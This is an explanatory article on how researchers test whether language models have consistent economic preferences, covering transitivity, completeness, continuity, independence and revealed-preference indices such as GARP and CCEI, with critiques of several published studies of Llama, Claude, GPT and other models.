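The triangle inequality must hold for every three options, however they are labeled A, B and C. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities fit some mixture of rankings. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions to fit such a mixture.

Neither version of transitivity implies the other.

| Choice probabilities | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
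|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong leanings and a weak one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Passes, since all three are above ½ | Fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails, since P(A,C) is below ½ | Passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 |

A chooser can also fail the mixture model without having cyclical preferences. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of someone who always prefers A to B and B to C, and A to C, but sometimes misreads a question or presses the wrong button. If these errors affect 10% of the choices between A and B, 10% of those between B and C, and 30% of those between A and C, the person picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The sum is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1.

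Slips and changes of ranking are explanations of human behavior. When a language model answers each question in a fresh conversation, the software draws each answer separately, and no ranking carries over from one question to the next. Song and colleagues accept this and use the two versions only to describe output. That is reasonable, but it makes a pass less useful to the person with the three mortgages. With the equal mixture in the table, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 1/27, so the advice is circular one time in three. The figure is almost the same, at 33%, when the probabilities are 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. Coin tosses would produce a cycle only 25% of the time, so a language model could pass either test and still contradict itself more often than if its answers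 were random.

The temperature setting also matters because it changes the size of a majority, which the triangle inequality depends on, though it can't reverse the majority. If "1" and "2" are the only possible answers, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 at temperature 1 become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55 at temperature 2. The sum (the first two minus the third) falls from 1.2 to 0.95, so a language model that failed the test of the mixture model now passes it, only because its answers are more random.

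### Do people have cyclical preferences?

Statisticians later challenged Tversky's analysis. Twenty choices are a small sample, so a person whose true choice probabilities satisfy a condition can still violate it by chance. Standard significance tests don't work for conditions made of inequalities. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with a correct test, and only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then compared the same data with the mixture model. Tversky had chosen the eight students because they seemed prone to cycles. Six of them had violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one had clearly done so by more than chance would explain.

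Regenwetter and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars. Another had equal average payouts of $8.80, to make the choices harder, and the third had prizes such as 40 film rentals or seven paperbacks. Unrelated gambles in between made earlier answers hard to remember. One student broke the mixture model significantly in both cash sets, and nobody else did in any set. The test was strong enough to find violations, since it detected about 77% of 1,000 simulated choosers who broke the model.

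Counting cycles can be badly misleading, though it would be simpler. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers higher numbers to lower ones, from 0 to 101, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, their preferences contain one cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If they instead prefer 0 to 101, there are 100 such cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, reversing a single answer would make the preferences transitive.

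Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but also objected to the new test. Suppose two people each answer three questions, about A and B, B and C, and A and C, in each of 100 rounds. The first follows the ranking ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. The second answers in a cycle every round, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds and the reverse in the other 34. For each pair, the two people choose each option in practically the same share of rounds, and both people's shares satisfy the triangle inequality. A test that uses only those shares therefore can't distinguish a person who always follows a ranking from one who always answers in a cycle.

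Birnbaum proposes asking each question twice in the same short session and analysing whole patterns of answers. If a person answers the same question differently within a session, the analysis treats one answer as an error, not as a change of preference. If the chance of an error on each occasion is e, the chance of making an error on exactly one of the two occasions is 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. Researchers can then use the estimated error rates to work out how often the underlying preferences form a ranking and how often they form a cycle.

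In his later study, Birnbaum asked 22 people each question 60 times over 30 sessions. The questions included gambles such as these, with three equally likely prizes in each:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y always pays 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

Suppose gamble X pays more than gamble Y two times out of three, and Y pays more than gamble Z two times out of three, but Z pays more than X five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. In a study of 22 people, seven showed significant evidence of cyclical preferences at least some of the time, while most were consistent with transitivity. Fourteen seemed to change their preferences during the study. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results, and *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026)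 describes violations as rare and subject to debate.

Birnbaum's objection is weaker for a language model that answers each question separately. If each answer is an independent draw, the choice probabilities determine how often every pattern of answers will occur, so a tester who knows them can't miss a respondent whose choices form a cycle in every round. The objection would apply again if a tester put all the questions into one long conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

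### Sixty thousand answers from ten Llama models

Song and colleagues applied these methods to ten of Meta's Llama models. Six were versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and four were versions of Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned. Three of the five sets of gambles came from Tversky. The other two came from *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014), which started from the premise that studies of people disagree because researchers model the variation in choices differently.

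Five gambles make ten pairs, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They used six wordings, which gave the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. They repeated every question with ten random seeds, the starting values for software's random number generation. Across all the language models and gamble sets, this produced 5 × 20 × 6 × 10 × 10 = 60,000 answers, each a single token. The researchers then combined the answers from both orders, which gave them 20 answers per pair for each combination of model, gamble set and wording.

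One of the gamble sets Song and colleagues used may have been easier than they intended. The last two gambles in Tversky's second set have a 14/24 and a 16/24 chance of winning, but Song and colleagues list them at 10/24 and 11/24. If the prompts to the Llama models used those numbers, one gamble offered the same chance of winning as another for a smaller prize, and one had both a lower chance and a smaller prize than another. The discrepancy may only be a misprint.

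The researchers judged each set of answers by calculating Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin favours heads, and the other that it could have any bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the first hypothesis covers half of the possibilities. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, about 99% of the probability lies in that half, so the Bayes factor is 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. After only five heads, about 1.3% lies there, and the Bayes factor is about 0.03.

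Five gambles form ten pairs, each with its own choice probability, and the rival hypothesis lets each probability take any value. Weak stochastic transitivity allows only 12% of the possible combinations, and the mixture model only 5%. If all combinations are equally likely beforehand, even perfect data can't push the Bayes factor above about 8.5 for weak stochastic transitivity or 20 for the mixture model. Song and colleagues treated a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

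Eleven of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316. Ten of these counted against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from instruction-tuned models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight occurred when the question gave chances as percentages, six of them with a dollar sign before the prize. Since 7/24 and 29.17% are practically the same chance, the format shouldn't matter. But there were few such results and most came from one language model, so this is weak evidence about number formats in general.

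The researchers concluded that the Llama models largely satisfied transitivity. They suggested that the extra training of the instruction-tuned models had made their answers more variable, which might explain the failures.

### What if a language model always names the first gamble?

Suppose a language model answers "Gamble 1" every time, whatever the gambles are. It takes A when the question lists A first, and B when it lists B first. Once a researcher merges the two orders, A wins 10 times out of 20, and so does every other gamble in every pair. All ten choice probabilities come out at ½. They satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because ½ is at least ½. They satisfy the triangle inequality too, because ½ + ½ − ½ is only ½. This language model has passed both tests without using a single prize or probability. (There are other ways to pass a consistency test without having preferences,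 but merging the two orders is what lets this one through.)

Its Bayes factors would look like support for the mixture model. When every pair is tied at 10 out of 20, the true probabilities could lie slightly to either side of ½, and every pattern of majorities is equally likely. About 12% of the patterns form a ranking, the same share as before the data, so the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is exactly 1. The mixture model gets a higher Bayes factor because ½ on every pair is the centre of the region it allows. Given the data, about 95% of the probability lies inside that region, which covers only 5% of the possibilities, so the Bayes factor is about 19, close to the maximum and well above the cut-off of 3.16.

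A language model that always follows one ranking produces clear majorities, so the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity comes close to its maximum of 8.5. But its choice probabilities lie exactly at the limit set by the triangle inequality (1 + 1 − 1 = 1). After 20 answers per pair, the true probabilities are still slightly uncertain, and many of the plausible values exceed that limit, so the mixture model gets less support. This study's design would therefore be expected to favor the mixture model when a chooser has no preferences and weak stochastic transitivity when its preferences are firm.

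The base models' data consistently favoured the mixture model. Among the ten Llama models, only Llama 3 70B Instruct produced data that generally favoured weak stochastic transitivity, so it may have chosen most consistently. This is an inference from the design, and it doesn't prove that the base models ignored the gambles, since they might have had real preferences that varied from run to run. Checking how often each language model named the gamble listed first could settle this, but the article doesn't report the choice counts behind its Bayes factors.

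The deduction also suggests a different explanation for the failures. Violating the triangle inequality requires two strong preferences and a weaker third, so a language model whose choice probabilities are all near ½ is unlikely to violate it. The base models may have passed because they were indifferent between the gambles, and some instruction-tuned models may have failed because their preferences were strong enough to conflict. If so, the results don't show that instruction tuning makes a language model less consistent.

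A smaller problem is that Song and colleagues reset the random seed before each question, so the answers to every pair were generated from the same few streams of random numbers. One unusual draw could affect many answers, which makes them less independent than the statistical method assumes. The article's list of ten seeds also contains one number twice. If that isn't a misprint, the 20 answers for each pair come from only 18 separate runs.

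Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid most of these problems. Seven of their 12 language models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them. For those seven, the researchers read the scores of the possible answers directly, so they needed no random draws. The language models chose between investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. Choosing by position is a realistic concern, because nine of the 12 gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average even when the two portfolios were identical.

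Buchanan and Foster also present each pair in both orders, but they combine the scores instead of the choices. Suppose a language model adds five points to the score of whichever option comes first, and one point to portfolio X because it prefers X to Y. When X comes first, it leads by six points and the model chooses it 99.8% of the time. When Y comes first, Y leads by four points and the model chooses X only 1.8% of the time. Combining the choices gives X about 51%, which can't be distinguished from indifference with 20 answers. Half the difference between the two leads, (6 − 4) ÷ 2, recovers the one point due to preference. The method assumes that the bonus for coming first is the same in both orders.

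### Results for newer language models

Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) are far behind current systems. Buchanan and Foster tested 12 language models and found that the share of portfolio triples ranked consistently ranged from 85.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for four others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that seven recent language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, passed its transitivity checks.

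A stricter test is strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Many researchers assume that a language model has one underlying score for each option and that its answers vary because of random noise. If the noise behaves the same way for every option, the choices must pass this test. A model that chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6 fails it, although its preferences contain no cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations for every language model on every dataset it covered, too large to explain as noise around one ranking. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. This fits the idea behind the mixture model, but counts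 against describing a language model with a single utility function.

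## How are completeness, continuity and independence tested?

Transitivity is the easiest of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms to test, since three answers are enough to expose a cycle. The other three are harder because completeness is about whether a preference exists at all, continuity is about infinitely many probabilities, and independence connects a choice between two gambles to a choice between two different ones. A tester has to turn each axiom into questions a model can answer, and those questions can easily measure something else.

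Tak and colleagues wrote questions to test all four axioms for *Sparks of Rationality*, the 2026 paper that found that reasoning tokens improve compliance. They tested open-weight models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". The software always chose the highest-scoring token, so random sampling couldn't make the answers inconsistent.

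| Axiom | Questions | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One pair of options, shown in both orders | The same option both times |
| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options | No cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | The choice switches once |
| Independence | Two gambles, then the same two mixed with a third | The same preference before and after |

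What such a test can find depends on the options. One published transitivity set compares telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent so that someone dies, and telling a truth that gets someone killed. In a cycle, each option wins one comparison and loses one. A model that puts saving the life first prefers the lie to both alternatives, so however it ranks the other two, its answers can't form a cycle.

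### Can a model answer that two options don't compare?

In the completeness test, a model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then sees the same options in reverse order. It fails if it picks a different option the second time or answers that it can't decide. But the instructions allow only "A", "B" or "Indifferent", so a model that can't compare the options would have to break the instructions to report that. The test therefore mostly measures whether the order of the options affects the answer.

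Buchanan and Foster, whose 12 models chose between investment portfolios, use "completeness" in a different sense. Their completeness index is the share of probability that a model gives to the permitted labels rather than to other tokens. Llama 3.1 70B scores only 0.758, and some of the remaining probability may go to formatting characters such as asterisks. A model that answers "A" to every question would get a perfect score on this index but zero on Tak and colleagues' test.

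Neither measure can detect a preferential gap, but a tester could look for one by adding a small bonus, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If a model answers "Indifferent" when offered two jobs, and still does when either one pays $500 a year more, the jobs are probably incomparable to it. The bonus has to be large enough to matter, or the model may be like the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar.

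### One switch doesn't prove continuity

The continuity test is a series of 21 questions about the gamble on $30 or $10. The cautious chooser from the earlier example, who was indifferent at a 60% chance of $30, would take the sure $20 below that point and the gamble above it. Tak and colleagues penalise a model that switches more than once. A model that takes the gamble at 40%, refuses it at 45% and takes it again at 50% has made a real mistake, because it has turned down a better gamble than one it accepted.

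However, continuity requires only at least one point of indifference, so there can be several. A chooser that the axiom is meant to exclude can also pass the test. Someone who won't accept any risk of ending up with $10 would take the sure $20 at every probability up to 95%, then switch to the gamble at 100%, when it has become a certain $30. They pass because they switch exactly once. Adding questions at 99% and 99.9% wouldn't help, because of the problem with finite sets of options that Andrews points out.

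Buchanan and Foster's version is more lenient. They start with a portfolio that a model likes less than a reference portfolio and change it in small steps into one that the model likes more than the reference. The model passes if it prefers the reference to at least one of the portfolios in between and prefers at least one of them to the reference. It could jump abruptly from one strong preference to the other, or switch three times, and still pass. All 12 models score 1.000, but the test is so lenient that this is not very informative.

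### Which questions could reveal a broken independence axiom?

Tak and colleagues publish this example for independence:

- A: a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10.
- B: a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10.

In this example, gamble A mixes a sure $30 with $10, and gamble B mixes a sure $20 with $10 in the same proportion. A pays more than B two times out of three and the same otherwise, so anyone who likes money will choose A without needing to calculate, including someone with Allais's preferences. A model could fail by misreading the question, but the example can't test for the kind of violation that made the independence axiom controversial.

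The instructions cause a second problem. In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues tell the model that its goal should be to maximise its monetary gain, because the options need a known order before a tester can construct the mixtures. But if the model takes the goal to mean maximising the average payout, every question has a correct answer, which is the same whether the model is cautious or bold. In the continuity test, for example, it should switch at 50%, where the gamble pays $20 on average. The tests then measure whether the model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic.

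*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) has a better pair of questions. The first offers $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. The second offers a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, which are the same two options, each mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. People often take the $3,000 in the first question and the chance of $4,000 in the second, which breaks independence. A model could do the same, since neither option in either question is plainly better. But a model following an instruction to maximise average payout would choose the chance of $4,000 both times, since $3,200 beats $3,000 and $800 beats $750, so the tester has to drop that instruction as well as change the gambles.

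An independence test can also miss a violation if the amounts are poorly chosen. Suppose a chooser ranks options by average payout but takes 15% off anything uncertain. It values an 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,720, so it prefers any sure prize larger than that. If the choice is instead between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of the smaller prize, the deduction applies to both options and doesn't affect their ranking. The chooser then takes the chance of $4,000 unless the smaller prize is above $3,200. Its choices therefore reverse only if the smaller prize is between $2,720 and $3,200. If the smaller prize is $2,500 or $3,500, the chooser passes the test.

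For recent models this window may be very narrow. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, took a gamble on 94.3% to 99.9% of trials when it paid more on average than the sure amount, and on at most 10% when it paid less. When the averages were equal, most of the models in the study usually took the sure amount, gambling on only 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. They seem to prefer certainty, but not enough to give up much money on average for it. If so, a tester might need to offer about $3,190 instead of $3,000 to see a reversal.

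A model that satisfies independence can also produce reversals if its answers are partly random. Suppose such a model scores the sure $3,000 two points above the gamble. Mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing cuts this difference in expected utility to a quarter, or half a point. At temperature 1, the model then chooses the $3,000 option 88% of the time in the first question and 62% in the second. It will switch from the $3,000 to the $4,000 prize in 33% of its pairs of answers and in the other direction in only 7%, which looks just like the human pattern. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) warns that the usual test is biased against expected utility for this reason. It cites a review in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the reversal in people, but also newer studies in which people valued the gambles instead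 of choosing between them, which found little support for it.

Even a reliable reversal doesn't show which axiom has failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who gives up completeness and keeps independence. If someone can't compare $3,000 with the gamble, taking the $3,000 doesn't show that they prefer it, so taking the other prize in the second question doesn't violate independence. A tester who can't detect preferential gaps therefore can't be sure of having found a violation of independence.

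### Why token scores fit a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster treat the score that a model gives to each answer label as a utility. Economists often explain variable choices with a random utility model, in which a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. For a label i with score uᵢ, at temperature τ, the total is

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where each εᵢ is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Buchanan and Foster prove that the probability of label i having the highest total is

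P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. This is exactly the formula that software uses to turn a language model's scores into probabilities.

One way to see why is to imagine that each token has an alarm clock that goes off at a random time. The clock for token i goes off at an average rate of exp(uᵢ/τ) times a minute. The chance that it goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, as in the formula. Taking the logarithm of each clock's waiting time, reversing its sign and multiplying by τ gives the token's score plus Gumbel noise. The clock with the shortest wait therefore has the highest total.

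The match is exact, but it would hold for any question, even a meaningless one. A model asked to choose between "A" and "B", with no portfolios attached, would still have scores for both labels, and the scores within a single question always form a ranking because they are numbers. Evidence that the scores reflect preferences between portfolios has to come from comparing different questions, as Buchanan and Foster's other indices do.

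The reflexivity index measures whether two labels get equal probability when they describe the same portfolio. The monotonicity index measures whether a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability. The independence of irrelevant alternatives index measures whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when the researchers add a third that is worse than both. The table also gives each model's estimated risk aversion, β.

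| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
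| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Every model scores 1.000 for both monotonicity and continuity. The researchers calculate these indices, like those for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, after removing the effect of position from the scores. Someone who asks a model only once gets an answer that still includes that effect.

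Buchanan and Foster argue that poor reflexivity has no economic consequence, because it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks. But their appendix shows that the same position bias also affects choices between different portfolios. They gave the seven open-weight models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position twice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one offered more return for more risk, and in 42% where the two were about equally good. Investors are most likely to ask for advice about these harder choices.

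### Irrelevant alternatives and the independence axiom

Independence of irrelevant alternatives differs from the independence axiom. It concerns adding an option to the list, whereas the axiom concerns mixing a third gamble into both existing options. Someone with Allais's preferences may have a fixed ranking of all gambles and always take the highest-ranked one available. Adding a gamble they rank below their choice never changes that choice, so they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives but violate the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster don't test the independence axiom.

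Their version of the condition is also stricter than requiring the choice to stay the same. If adding the third portfolio changes the odds between the first two by a factor of k, the index is 2 ÷ (1 + k). Suppose a model favours X over Y by 30 to 1, and the new option reduces this to 10 to 1. The odds have changed by a factor of three, so the index is only 0.5, though the model still clearly prefers X. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* also uses film recommendations to test a condition that Sen proposed. If a film is the top choice from a long list, it should remain the top choice from any shorter list that includes it. The model in the example above would satisfy this condition.

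An indecisive model also has an advantage on the odds-based index, because a third option has less room to change the odds when all of the model's scores are close together. Llama 3.1 8B has the best result, 0.920, and its scores respond least to differences between portfolios, by 0.039 points per unit of utility. Gemma 4 has the worst result, 0.122, and its scores respond most, by 1.482 points. The other five open-weight models fall almost perfectly in order between them. The five proprietary models don't follow this pattern, but for most of them the researchers had to estimate the odds from repeated answers. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position is responsible instead. That could be part of the explanation, although Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios fairly evenly and still scores only 0.327.

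### How cautious are the models?

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with an average return of μ percent and a standard deviation of σ percent has the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

All 12 estimates of β are positive, which means that the models dislike risk. The estimates range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. With Qwen's β, the utilities are 4.6 and 7.8, so the formula predicts that Qwen will choose the riskier portfolio. With Ministral's β, they are 1.0 and −3.6, so it predicts that Ministral will choose the safer one. Two people with the same savings could therefore get opposite advice because they use different models.

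They could also get opposite advice from the same model. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with the open-weight models and two other wordings of the question, one of them a compact list of the same figures. Ministral's β fell to 0.0043 with both, which is low enough to reverse the prediction above. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.0091 to 0.00015 with the compact list, and so from one of the most cautious models to almost indifferent to risk. Transitivity stayed at or above 0.89 for all seven models with every wording. A model can therefore rank portfolios consistently each time and still have a different attitude to risk when the question looks different. (The researchers could also train a chosen attitude to risk into a model.)

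### Does reasoning make models more consistent?

A separate set of gambles in Tak and colleagues' study suggests why a reasoning mode improved compliance. The researchers offered models a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with an average payout between 15% below and 15% above that amount. Without reasoning, models were often about as likely to gamble when the average payout was lower than the sure amount as when it was higher. With reasoning, they switched sharply to the gamble where the two were equal, even though the prompts contained no instruction to maximise money. A model that always calculates the average payouts and takes the larger satisfies all four axioms automatically.

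Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compare reasoning and conversational models with human subjects and with an agent that maximises expected payoff. A model can choose differently from that agent without breaking an axiom, because risk-averse choices can also be consistent.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position grew relative to the effect of returns in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first originally had as much effect as about 4.5 percentage points of average return, and this rose to about 14 points with an explanation. The effect also grew for Qwen 3 8B, but it now favoured the second option. Tak and colleagues may have got a more encouraging result because their reasoning models had been trained to explain themselves, while these models were only instructed to.

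### Urns, prices and emotions

Some oddities remained in Tak and colleagues' study even with reasoning on. They offered models $30 for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. Olmo 3 Instruct largely picked whichever urn came first, which made it seem to have no preference.

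This near-complete ambiguity aversion could reflect only a very slight preference for the known urn, because the software always took the highest-scoring token and so would give the same answer every time. Raising the prize on the unknown urn to $35 would show how strong the preference was. The question also omits the second half of Ellsberg's puzzle, the bet on a black ball. A model could consistently avoid the unknown urn when betting on red because it expects fewer red balls there. To find a contradiction, a tester would have to offer the same prize for a black ball and see whether the model still chose the known urn.

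The models' prices for everyday objects are more clearly faulty. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B would pay $7.89 on average for items such as a mug or a notebook, but would sell them for $5.17. People usually make the opposite mistake and ask too much for things they own, so they miss some good trades. A trader could sell Qwen the items, buy them back and make an average of $2.72 on each. Tak and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to name a fair price instead of one that serves their own interests.

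The researchers also tried to induce anger, joy, sadness and fear in the models, either by prompting a model to pretend to feel the emotion or by adding a pattern derived from emotional text to its internal activity. Both methods lowered compliance with the axioms. Even mild prompted fear could almost stop Qwen3 4B from gambling, whereas the internal method had more gradual effects. As the researchers strengthened the fear pattern, the model went from weighing losses about the same as equal gains to weighing them about one and a half times as much.

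The extra caution doesn't break any axiom. The drop in compliance means the model broke the axioms more often, but the prompts may be part of the reason. In the continuity and independence tests with prompted emotions, the model had to act like someone who was frightened or angry and also maximise its money. It may have followed one instruction on some questions and the other on the rest.

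## How is consistency measured across a whole set of answers?

The tests described so far compare a few answers at a time, and most give only a pass or fail result. But a set of answers can be inconsistent as a whole even if every pair is consistent, and a contradiction over a few cents matters less than one over half a budget. Economists have methods that check all the answers together and measure the size of the inconsistency. Andrews recommends three of them, for spending choices, probabilities and investments.

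### What a basket of fruit reveals

When a shopper spends a whole budget, the purchase suggests that they like the chosen bundle at least as much as anything else the same money could have bought. It therefore reveals more about their preferences than a choice between two options would.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Four apples and two pears would have cost $8. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears, when two apples and four pears would have cost $8. Each week the shopper turned down the other week's bundle, even though buying it would have left $2 for extra fruit. If the shopper prefers more fruit to less, each bundle must be strictly better than the other, which is impossible.

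The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts, including ones that involve several purchases. Economists call bundle X directly revealed preferred to bundle Y if the shopper bought X when Y was affordable. X is revealed preferred to Y if a chain of these direct preferences leads from X to Y. If X is revealed preferred to Y, GARP requires that X was not cheaper than Y when the shopper bought Y.

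The chains matter because a check of pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose a customer has $2 a day for one drink.

| Day | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Tea |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Coffee |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Juice |

No two days conflict, because on each day one of the other drinks was too expensive. But the customer chose tea over cheaper coffee, coffee over cheaper juice, and juice over cheaper tea, so the three days together violate GARP.

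In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The theorem assumes only that the shopper could improve on any bundle by changing it slightly. Echenique (2019) points out in *New developments in revealed preference theory* that if any such utility function fits the purchases, so does one that always rises with more of each good and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. Spending data of this kind therefore can't show that a shopper's tastes lack these properties.

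Afriat's theorem also reduces the search for a utility function to arithmetic. Give each purchase t a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for the value of an extra dollar at the time. A utility function exists exactly when some choice of these numbers satisfies, for every two purchases s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t)

For the fruit, the two conditions are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no numbers work. If the shopper had instead bought four apples and three pears in the first week, and three apples and four pears in the second, the bundle not bought would have cost $11 each week. The right-hand sides would then be positive, and equal utilities would satisfy both conditions. The smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, for a apples and b pears, is one utility function that fits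 these purchases.

### How much money does a conflict waste?

Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a set of purchases violates GARP, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It counts a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no conflict remains. In the fruit example, each rejected bundle cost $8 and the shopper spent $10, so the index is 0.8, meaning the shopper wasted up to 20% of the budget. The index for the customer in the drinks example is 0.5.

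The index reflects only the worst conflict, so a shopper with one conflict at 0.8 gets the same score as a shopper with ten such conflicts. It can also miss a violation when two bundles cost the same. Suppose apples and pears both cost $1, and a shopper buys two apples and three pears when three apples and two pears would also have cost $5. Later, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper buys three apples and two pears for $8, though two apples and three pears would have cost $7. These choices violate GARP, but reducing the first budget by a fraction of a cent removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that a tester can avoid this by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, because exact ties then almost never occur.

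Another approach measures how much an exploiter could earn. If the two sets of fruit prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle when it cost $8 and sell it to the shopper when it cost $10, making $4 on every $20 of sales. Money-pump indices of this kind are positive exactly when GARP fails. But according to Andrews, they can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

### Language models with a budget

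In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. The goods were payouts from two risky assets in one version, money now and money in a month in a second, money for the decision maker and money for a stranger in a third, and meat and tomatoes in a fourth. They ran each version 100 times.

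The average index was 0.997 to 0.999 in all four versions, and 81 to 95 of every 100 runs satisfied GARP. People who did the same tasks averaged 0.963 to 0.985, while 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

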